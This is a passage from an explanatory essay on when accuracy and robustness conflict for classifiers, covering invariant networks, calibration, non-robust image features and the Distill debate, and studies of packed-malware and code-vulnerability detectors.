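*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier bound that in effect treated all members of a group as equally common. The researchers tested it with pairs of pictures of three coloured ducks. The second picture showed the ducks turned by one of eight angles, and a network had to name the angle. In one version, they reversed the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. If a network must give the same answer however the whole scene is turned, its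 answer cannot depend on which duck is on the left. Reversing the sign makes no difference for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six angles the network can be right only half the time. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and its measured accuracy matched this. An ordinary network without the constraint did better.

Dian Wang and colleagues tested networks on printed digits, where turning a 6 upside down gives a 9. They calculated that a network insensitive to quarter turns and reflections could classify at most 90% of digits correctly, but it classified 92.5% correctly, compared with 96.6% for an unconstrained network. They suspect that in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6, which would mean that the two don't belong in one group and 90% was not a true upper limit. As they expected, the constrained network did worst on 6s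 and 9s, with accuracies of 63% and 76%, compared with at least 93% on every other digit. Turning a 6 into a 9 changes its meaning, but the formula for lost accuracy uses only the probabilities and the groups, so it applies whether or not a transformation preserves meaning.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

Many classifiers report a confidence along with each label. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends total dissent to this measure.

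With two labels, they assume that the classifier is right at least half the time at every confidence level. If invariance forces it to be wrong on at least a share m of the inputs at every level, its calibration error is at most 1 − m. The worst case is a classifier that is right as often as it can be but reports zero confidence. They also prove a lower bound, using the fact that a reported confidence is too low if it is below the lowest accuracy the classifier could have. These bounds allow a wide range of calibration errors. In one of their examples the upper bound is 0.9, and in another the lower bound is about 0.001.

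Invariance need not harm calibration. A detector that ignores the pattern and calls each of the 1,000 programs ransomware with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and stays so however many ransomware authors copy the pattern. The detector that uses the pattern is also calibrated on clean data, where it labels programs with the pattern "zip tool" with 95.7% confidence. Once all the ransomware contains the pattern, only 18.4% of programs with the pattern are zip tools, and the detector's calibration error rises to about 0.78.

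Networks that must learn their confidence from data may do worse. Berman and colleagues trained an invariant network on artificial spirals of points whose labels conflicted with its symmetry to varying degrees. When most of the data conflicted, the network's accuracy was below about 70%, and its calibration error reached 25%. On photographs of galaxies, whose type does not depend on their orientation, building more rotations into the network generally raised accuracy but did not similarly improve calibration error.

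### Attacks limited by distance

If the attacker may move an input by at most a distance r, inputs do not divide into separate groups whose members must share a label. The attacker can move one input from 0 to r and another from r to 2r, but cannot move the first to 2r. The sets of inputs the attacker can reach from different starting points can overlap, but no chain of steps forces distant inputs to share a label.

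Labels can still conflict within a feasible set. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can alter to get another label. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into intervals of length r whose labels alternate. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes no ordinary errors, but every point is within r of an interval with the other label, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to r reduces its accuracy to zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attacker.

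The adversarial Bayes classifier is the classifier with the highest robust accuracy under such attacks. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) explains why it is hard to find. Choosing the best label for each point separately maximizes ordinary accuracy, but this doesn't work for robust accuracy, because a point's label affects every input from which an attacker can reach that point. Equivalence groups don't overlap, so one can choose the best label for each group separately.

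Overlapping feasible sets can also reduce accuracy much less than groups do. One of Frank's examples spreads the inputs evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive with probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes-optimal classifier switches from negative to positive at 0 and has a clean accuracy of 75%. If the attacker can move an input by up to 0.2, the highest possible robust accuracy is 60%. The same classifier achieves it, so getting the best robust accuracy doesn't require giving up any clean accuracy. If the attacker could repeat the move without limit, all the inputs would form one group, and the best invariant classifier would have an accuracy of only 50%.

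That example has many adversarial Bayes classifiers. Any switching point between −0.2 and 0.2 gives 60% robust accuracy, but at either end of this range clean accuracy is 70% instead of 75%. A designer who looked only at robust accuracy could lose 5 points of clean accuracy with no gain in robustness. Frank also bounds the loss for data on a line. Suppose the Bayes-optimal classifier and an adversarial Bayes classifier each label M intervals positive, with corresponding endpoints at most r apart, and neither label's density exceeds K. Their clean accuracies then differ by at most 4rMK. This bound is small if the labels change rarely compared with the attacker's reach, a condition that Zhang and colleagues' alternating intervals do not meet.

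### Losses from the distribution and losses from training

Wang and colleagues distinguish two sources of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The trade-off is distributional if the attacker's feasible set mixes inputs with different Bayes-optimal labels, and algorithmic if it comes from a model that is too simple, too few training examples, biased training data or a poor learning method. The 17.2 points in the ransomware example are distributional, so training would not recover them for a detector that has to ignore the pattern.

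They call the distributional trade-off inevitable because no classifier can have both the best accuracy and the best robustness. This is true if "best robustness" means giving a consistent answer at every input. But in Frank's example with the switch at 0, one classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, even though feasible sets near the switch contain inputs with different most likely labels. The attacker still lowers accuracy by 15 points, but designing for the attack does not reduce clean accuracy.

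Training can lose accuracy even when requiring invariance doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy. Dian Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. They built its control network so that mirroring the scene would mirror the robot's action, which is wrong for this task. But they gave the two sides of the workspace different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never appeared in the data and the total dissent was zero. The network could in principle have learned to recognise left and right from the shades, but it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network that could tell left from right directly.

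Zero dissent does not always mean lower accuracy. In most versions of the duck experiment, changes such as a tilted camera meant that applying the symmetry also produced only pictures outside the data. In those versions, the symmetric network did better than the ordinary one, especially with few training examples.

Invariance can also make up for a model that is too simple. Wang and colleagues construct a task with five yes-or-no features, two of which are interchangeable, like two copies of the same system function. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot label every input correctly. It counts the interchangeable features twice when both are present, although having both means no more than having one. Merging them into a single feature that records whether either is present lets a linear model label every input correctly. In this task,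 the invariant model is more accurate even on clean data.

Measured accuracy alone does not separate the two kinds of loss. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Frank cites more than 99% accuracy without an attacker and a robust accuracy of 71% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To calculate how much of that gap comes from the distribution, we would need to know how often each picture occurs and which labels lie within the attacker's reach. Dian Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their own bounds is that they require this kind of knowledge.

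## Whether image data contain such features

A tiny change to a photograph often changes a neural network's answer. The change may have altered the most likely label, as the secret pattern did for the ransomware, so that even the Bayes-optimal classifier would answer differently. Or the most likely label may have stayed the same, and the network answers differently because it learned the data badly. For the ransomware, a table of probabilities showed which explanation was correct. Nobody has such a table for photographs, so researchers have built artificial image data with known probabilities and looked for indirect evidence in real data.

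### Colour in Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, planted a non-semantic feature in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in shades of grey. They built their version, Colored MNIST, in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the provisional label 1.
2. A random 25% of the images switch to the other label. The result is the final label.
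3. Images with final label 1 become red and those with final label 0 become green, except that a fixed share get the opposite colour. This share is 20% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

Judging by shape alone, the odds are 3 to 1 that the final label of a picture of a 7 is 1. In the first training set, 80% of images with label 1 are red, compared with 20% of those with label 0, so red has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 12 to 1. Green lowers them to 3 to 4, so the most likely label for a green 7 is 0.

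| Data | P(label 1) for a red 7 | P(label 1) for a green 7 | Best accuracy using colour | Best accuracy ignoring colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 0.92 | 0.43 | 80% | 75% |
| Second training set | 0.96 | 0.25 | 90% | 75% |
| Test set | 0.25 | 0.96 | 90% | 75% |

Recolouring any digit changes its most likely label in all three sets, even though the image still shows the same digit. The association between colour and label is reversed in the test set.

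The effect depends on switching 25% of the labels. If none were switched, the shape would determine the label and colour would add no information. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for its colour, and includes a version that switches only 10% of labels, so the odds from the shape are 9 to 1. In that version's training data, the colour is wrong for 20% or 25% of images, which gives likelihood ratios of 4 and 3. Both are below 9, so colour still carries information about the label but cannot change which label is most likely.

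Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary network on both training sets together. It reached 87.4% accuracy on those sets and 17.1% on the test set. The best possible accuracy on new images like the training images is 85%, so the network had presumably also memorised some of the random switches. A network given the images in greyscale reached 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. The first network relied on colour, which gave the right answers for its training distribution but failed when the distribution changed.

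Ordinary photographs may differ from Colored MNIST in how much their visible content reveals about the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a conversation between two invented students. One argues that people label photographs by looking at them, often with several people checking each label, so the picture very nearly determines the label. A change that people can't see would then rarely alter the most likely label. The other student points out that some labels come from elsewhere; an X-ray image, for example, may be labeled with the result of a biopsy. The visible content then leaves real doubt about the label, and a faint trace of the scanner that took the picture could change which label is most likely.

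### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how thousands of faint features could together have the same effect as a single conspicuous one like colour. In its model, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The first, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the others follows a normal distribution with mean m·y and variance 1, where m is small.

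Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and m = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can't turn x₁ from 1 into −1, but can move the average from around 0.03y to around −0.03y, so that its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time.

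This attack changes the most likely label itself. By Bayes' rule,

log [P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)] = x₁ log(p / (1 − p)) + 2m (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

The first term is either 2.9 or −2.9. The second term is typically about 18 in favour of the true label before the attack and about 18 against it afterwards. The Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction therefore changes on about 99% of inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2m, then

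robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

The reason is that the attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class, so an attacked input whose x₁ is right looks exactly like a clean input from that class whose x₁ is wrong. Clean inputs whose x₁ is wrong make up a share 1 − p of the data. Suppose the classifier follows x₁ on a fraction q of them. It is wrong each time, which lowers clean accuracy by (1 − p)q, so q can be at most δ / (1 − p). Under attack, however, the classifier can be right about inputs whose x₁ is right only by following x₁. These inputs make up a share p of the data, so it gets at most pq of all inputs right this way. To be right about the remaining inputs, it would have to predict against both x₁ and the weak features, which would lower clean accuracy by more than it raised accuracy under attack.

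With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues looked in three image datasets for signs of the effect that the model shows is possible. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. This sometimes raised accuracy on unmodified images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. A loss caused only by a shortage of data should shrink as the data grow, so the result fits the model. But the loss could also come from the training method, in which case more images might not remove it either.

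### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea into a claim about real photographs. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels −1 and +1, two quantities describe it:

usefulness = E[y f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over allowed changes δ of y f(x + δ)]

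A feature is ρ-useful if its usefulness is at least ρ (with ρ > 0), and γ-robustly useful if its robust usefulness is at least γ. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a negative robust usefulness, so an attacker can make it correlate negatively with the label. In the numerical example above, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95, compared with 0.90 and 0.84 for x₁.

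Changing a useful, non-robust feature need not change any input's most likely label, because a feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label across the whole dataset. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on a non-robust feature, even though another classifier would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust without it.

Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded its internal representation of each training image, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image until the network's representation of it matched that of the training image, and gave the adjusted image the training image's label. In this "robustified" set, only the features that the robust network uses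 should still predict the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set by ordinary methods and tested them on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
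| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The limits are Euclidean distances between images. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The networks in the last two rows differ only in their training images, but one is somewhat robust and the other has almost no robustness. So vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. But the robustified images also contain information that an adversarially trained network had learned, and the network trained on them lost 10 points of clean accuracy.

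The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. For example, a picture of a dog, changed in a way nobody can see, is labelled "cat". The researchers chose the targets at random in one version and used a fixed target for each original class in the other, so that all the dogs received the same wrong label. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

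| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets is the more striking figure. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that learned only what people can see would call every dog a cat and get almost nothing right. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images. When they made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, that share rose to 65.5% and accuracy fell to 5.8%.

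The change that pushes a dog towards "cat" seems to contain something that ordinary pictures of cats also contain. Photographs would then have faint patterns that help predict their labels, much as the zip tools had theirs. This doesn't imply that the changed dog's most likely label is "cat". One can count the labels of green 7s in Colored MNIST because it contains thousands of them, but CIFAR-10 has no comparable supply of dogs with the faint pattern of a cat. If such pictures did appear in the clean distribution, the people labelling them would see dogs and presumably label them that way. Their most likely label would then be "dog", even if the pattern predicts "cat" well across the whole dataset.

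### The debate in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies. Two of the comments question how much of the accuracy comes from non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes also carry weak traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the changed CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal test set, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%, less than guessing would, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

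Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without changing any images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for a short time, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argues that the wrong answers contain information about how the first network works, which lets the second partly copy it. In a more extreme case, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

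Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying a network's features is exactly what they had in mind, because the copy could not do well on normal images if those features were useless there. This is a fair reply, since anything that raises accuracy on the test set must predict labels on clean data. But the clothing example shows that a network can learn a useful rule from pictures that don't contain the thing the rule is about. The 43.7% therefore need not mean that each changed image contains a piece of a real cat.

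Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also criticized the definition of a non-robust feature. He mixed a useful, robust feature with a useless one that a small change can swing widely. The mixture still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation, so the mixture counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point but argued that their fixed-target experiment excludes such mixtures, because an attack would change only the useless part and a network trained on the result would associate the robust part with the wrong class.

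Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition empty because every distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that contain no information about the target class. The usual method changes an image step by step in whatever direction increases the attacked network's confidence in the target class. Nakkiran also tried to keep ten other networks, trained on the same data, confident in the original class. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.

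| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the changed images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows repeat the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing except the visible, wrong connection between pictures and labels. These images fool one particular network because of a quirk in it. If the changes had altered the most likely label, other accurate networks should have changed their answers too.

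Nakkiran's second example uses a known distribution in which each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier gives the same answer even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. The most likely label of a white image is the label for white, with a probability of 90%, whatever the pixel noise. Yet when Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

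Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, or to the dataset alone. They claimed that fixing faults in the training method will not eliminate all such examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, whereas examples made by the usual method often do, as one would expect if networks trained on the same data learn the same faint patterns. Both sides thus accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

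### Patterns that only some training methods use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for more than predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then trained networks on them with ordinary labelled training and with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images.

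A feature's score is the lowest of its four ratios. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Non-robust features worked well in ordinary training but poorly in the other three kinds of training. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for a network trained in one way rarely fool networks trained in another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, like a meaningless mark that someone planted in the training images of one class.

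A feature's effect on the most likely label, though, doesn't depend on how many training methods can use it. The zip tools' secret pattern changes the most likely label, yet it would probably fail this test too, since training without labels does little to make a network detect it. A planted mark also changes the most likely label, as long as it appears mainly in one class. The low score weakens the idea that non-robust features capture something about the animals and vehicles in the pictures, but it doesn't show how strongly those features predict the labels.

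Li and colleagues also re-examined the robustified images using stronger attacks. A network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 18.93% against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 12.37% when the attacks could instead change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Removing features from the data therefore gives much less protection than adversarial training. They suggest that vulnerability comes from both the data and the models.

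### Images with a known Bayes-optimal classifier

A more direct approach is to generate realistic images from a known distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the most likely label of any image, including an attacked one. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, did this for 15 two-class tasks. Twelve used photographs of faces, with classes such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and three used handwritten digits. For each class, they fitted a mixture of many normal distributions to the real images and then drew new images from it. The new images look slightly blurred but are recognisable. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class whose mixture gives an image the higher probability density. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every task.

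Whether a small change can alter the most likely label depends on how the two classes vary. Suppose that in one direction (a combination of pixel values), images of class A vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and images of class B with a standard deviation of 1. At zero, A has 100 times the density of B, but A's density falls off so steeply that B's is higher beyond a distance of about 0.03. Even if everything else in the image favoured A by a million to one, the most likely label would change at about 0.06. An image of class A with a little extra noise would then most likely belong to B, because noisy images almost never occur in A. If both classes had a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero, the position in this direction would not help distinguish the classes, and an attacker would gain nothing by changing it.

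Richardson and Weiss proved general versions of both cases. If the classes have the same small amount of variation outside the range of normal images, and their ranges are d apart at the closest points, then almost no image changes its most likely label when an attacker moves it by less than d/2. If one class has almost no variation in a direction where the other varies freely, a very small change can alter the most likely label of almost any image in the first class. Neither result depends on the number of pixels.

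They then made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each task. To create the asymmetry, they added a small group of very noisy images to each class. On the task of telling male from female faces, the average Euclidean distance needed to change the Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction was 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. For these images, people can hardly see changes below about 1.5, while changes of around 3 make a face look clearly different. So a barely visible change can alter the most likely label of a realistic image if the distribution is asymmetric in this way.

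The data in the symmetric versions do not force a classifier to be vulnerable to small changes. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, on all 15, and every network was accurate but still vulnerable. On the "smiling" task, fooling the network took an average change of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Making the networks wider or deeper, or training them on up to a million images, did not help. Fooling a support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, took a change of 2.23 with a curved boundary and only 0.58 with a straight one.

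How far this result applies to real photographs depends on whether they are more like the symmetric or the asymmetric versions, and Richardson and Weiss chose the amount of noise themselves. They repeated the comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the support vector machine with a curved boundary was again more robust. But on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was on average 7% lower than that of the networks, so it may have been more robust because it did not use faint patterns that the networks used. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain asymmetries, and that different classifiers could then trade off accuracy and robustness differently.

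### How close the classes come

We can also measure how far apart the classes are in real data. Suppose any two images with different labels are more than 2r apart, and an attacker moves one of them by at most r. The attacked image is then still closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest original image would therefore label every image correctly, whether or not it had been attacked. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) compared the distances between classes in standard image datasets with the usual attack sizes, and found the classes far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist in principle.

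*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about CIFAR-10. It estimates that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the right answer under every allowed change. The best methods had raised this share from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if the estimate is right, they were already close to the limit.

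The argument starts from the requirement that a robust classifier give an image's label to every version of it the attacker can produce. One can therefore blur the data, spreading each image's probability evenly over those versions, and calculate the Bayes error of the resulting distribution. Where blurred classes overlap, no classifier can be right about both. Blurring raised the Bayes error in all the datasets examined.

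If classes were more than 2r apart everywhere, blurring them by r could not make them overlap. The two conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what lies between the images in the dataset. Distance measurements cover only the collected images and treat their recorded labels as certain. The Bayes-error argument covers the whole distribution, including images outside the dataset, and allows for uncertain labels. Its example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind.

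But CIFAR-10 records only one label per picture, so any figure for the overlap depends on how the missing probabilities are estimated. Such estimates can be far off, since the answers people gave for CIFAR-10H put the Bayes error above the error of an existing classifier. The estimated limit of 67.49% is also hard to reconcile with the robust accuracy of 71% that Frank cites for CIFAR-10. The 71% comes from running attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so it may be too high. If it is roughly right, the estimated limit is too low, and an attacker can change the most likely label of fewer photographs than the estimate implies.

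## Evidence from programs, text and preference data

Researchers can check that an edit preserves meaning more easily in program code than in photographs. They can rename a variable or compress a file and know that the program still does the same thing. Such edits often change a model's answer, but this doesn't show that the most likely label changed, since a badly trained model also gives different answers to equivalent inputs. To show that the label changed, researchers must find that the non-semantic feature predicts it among inputs with the same meaning, and does so strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the input.

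A simple first check is to train a classifier on only the part of the input that supposedly can't settle the label, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. This classifier is called a partial-input baseline. For the 1,000 programs in the ransomware example, a baseline given only the secret pattern would be right 97.2% of the time, compared with 80% for always guessing "ransomware".

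Such a baseline can overstate or understate a feature's usefulness. A feature may predict the label over the whole dataset but add nothing once the meaning is known, as colour would in a version of Colored MNIST without switched labels. Conversely, a pattern that indicated zip tools among small programs and ransomware among large ones could be useless by itself but decisive once the program's size is known.

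### Packed malware

Packing is the closest real counterpart to the zip tools' pattern. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores the original when someone runs it. This changes most of the bytes in the file but not the program's behaviour. Malware authors pack programs to hide their code from scanners, and software companies pack theirs to protect them from copying.

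Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, collected 50,724 Windows programs. All 33,681 malicious programs were packed, as were 12,647 of the 17,043 harmless ones. They then ran the programs through nine widely used packers, except where a packer could not handle a file. In a check that also included files from their own packer, 94.56% of the resulting files behaved like the originals. Their detectors used features read from a file without running it.

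In one experiment, the researchers trained a detector on harmless programs packed with four of the packers and malware packed with the other five, then tested it with the packers swapped. Its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on which packers were in which group. Packers are easy to identify, since a classifier trained to do so had 99.99% precision and recall. In the detector's training data, every program packed with one of the four "good" packers was harmless, whatever else its file contained, so the most likely label depended on the packer, though the researchers had created that link by choosing which packers to use for each group.

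In ordinary use the connection is looser. Among files that an anti-malware company had analysed for its customers, 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the harmless programs were packed. At 50%, packing has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the same frequencies hold among programs that are otherwise alike, packing changes the most likely label only when malware makes up between 40% and 67% of them. An earlier study of web downloads, which Aghakhani and colleagues cite, found packers in 58% of malicious and 54% of harmless files, which narrows the range to between 48% and 52%. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that obfuscation, of which packing is one form, could itself be a useful sign of malware. On these figures packing would be a weak sign, although particular packers may be stronger ones. In the 2020 collection, 13 packers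 left recognisable traces only in malware.

The clearest result comes from the researchers' own packer, which encrypts the entire program. Files packed this way differ only in the features that depend on the encrypted part. A detector trained on them was still 72.67% accurate on a test set that was half malware. It relied mainly on file size and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, because the harmless programs in this collection tended to be larger. Without those two features, its accuracy was 56.85%, and it fell to 50% when the researchers also chose the remaining features from a balanced set of encrypted files.

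Using size or entropy can make a detector more accurate only if they change the most likely label of some of these files. A malware author could pad a file with meaningless bytes until "harmless" became the more likely label for a file of that size. Harmless programs tend to be larger in this collection, but they may not be in others.

Ordinary packers hide less. Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested a detector on one packer at a time, and it separated malware from harmless programs fairly well for each packer. The traces it used had little to do with behaviour. One useful clue was a sequence of bytes from the header of a .CAB archive, a Windows format for bundling files. It appeared in 39% of the harmless programs (6,717) and 4% of the malicious ones (1,269), a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of "harmless". The researchers also added byte sequences typical of harmless programs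 to malware without affecting its behaviour, and could produce an undetected version of every piece of malware that the detector had caught.

How much a detector relies on packing as a sign of malware depends on its training data. With no packed harmless programs in the training set, a detector labeled 99.76% of packed harmless test programs malicious. When all the harmless training programs were packed, the figure was 16.03%. Commercial scanners had apparently learned to rely on packing too. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on each file. Of these programs, 564 were each flagged by more than ten scanners.

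Those mistakes can also affect training data, because many researchers label their files by a vote of such scanners. A harmless program that has been packed may then enter a dataset as malware. Packing would change its most likely recorded label, although its correct label is still "harmless". The scanners' verdicts on the Windows files show only that the scanners rely on packing, whereas the fully encrypted files show that the most likely label changes, at least for a detector limited to those features.

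### Vulnerable functions

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash a program. Many researchers train models to decide whether a single function contains one. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) applied 11 edits to the test functions, such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters, or pasting code from the training set into it as a comment. None of the edits adds or removes a vulnerability.

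On Devign, a dataset of functions from two open-source projects, the six models tested lost an average of 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Renaming lowered accuracy by about one point or less, while adding an extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. The edit may remove or fake a clue that predicts the label in ordinary code, in which case the Bayes-optimal classifier would also lose accuracy. Alternatively, the models may lose accuracy because the edited code is unlike their training data.

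Retraining helps to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliarity. When Risse and Böhme made the same edit to the training functions, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy and ended up 0.7 points below where they began. The edited functions must therefore have kept nearly all the useful information. Any clues the edits destroyed were of little use to these models, and most of the original loss came from unfamiliarity. Training on one edit and testing on another made the loss about 30% larger than training on no edited data. These experiments mostly show that the models' predictions are unstable under such edits.

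The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which a small edit does change the correct label. They paired each vulnerable Devign function with its repaired version, which usually has almost the same text. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 43.4% accuracy on the pairs, compared with 65.7% on the normal test set. A model that gave both members of every pair the same answer would score exactly 50%, so a lower score means that models sometimes called the repaired version vulnerable and the flawed one safe. Their accuracy on the normal test set therefore did not come from detecting the flaws.

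The later paper *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) explains how those clues could be useful. Risse, Liu and Böhme examined 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable, and confirmed a vulnerability in 151. In all 151, the function alone was not enough to tell whether it was vulnerable. For example, one function divides by a number that its caller supplies, and crashes if that number is zero. Whether the number can be zero depends on code elsewhere in the program. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the researchers could also invent a context that would make the function vulnerable.

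The function's behaviour thus leaves the label open, which gives other features of the code a chance to change the most likely label. To find out whether such features predict the label, Risse and colleagues trained a classifier that received only a count of each word in the function, with no information about the order. They measured it by f1-score, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags everything gets an f1-score of 2v / (1 + v), where v is the share of vulnerable functions, and this gives a baseline for comparison:

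| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Flagging everything | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 9% | 86% | 96% |
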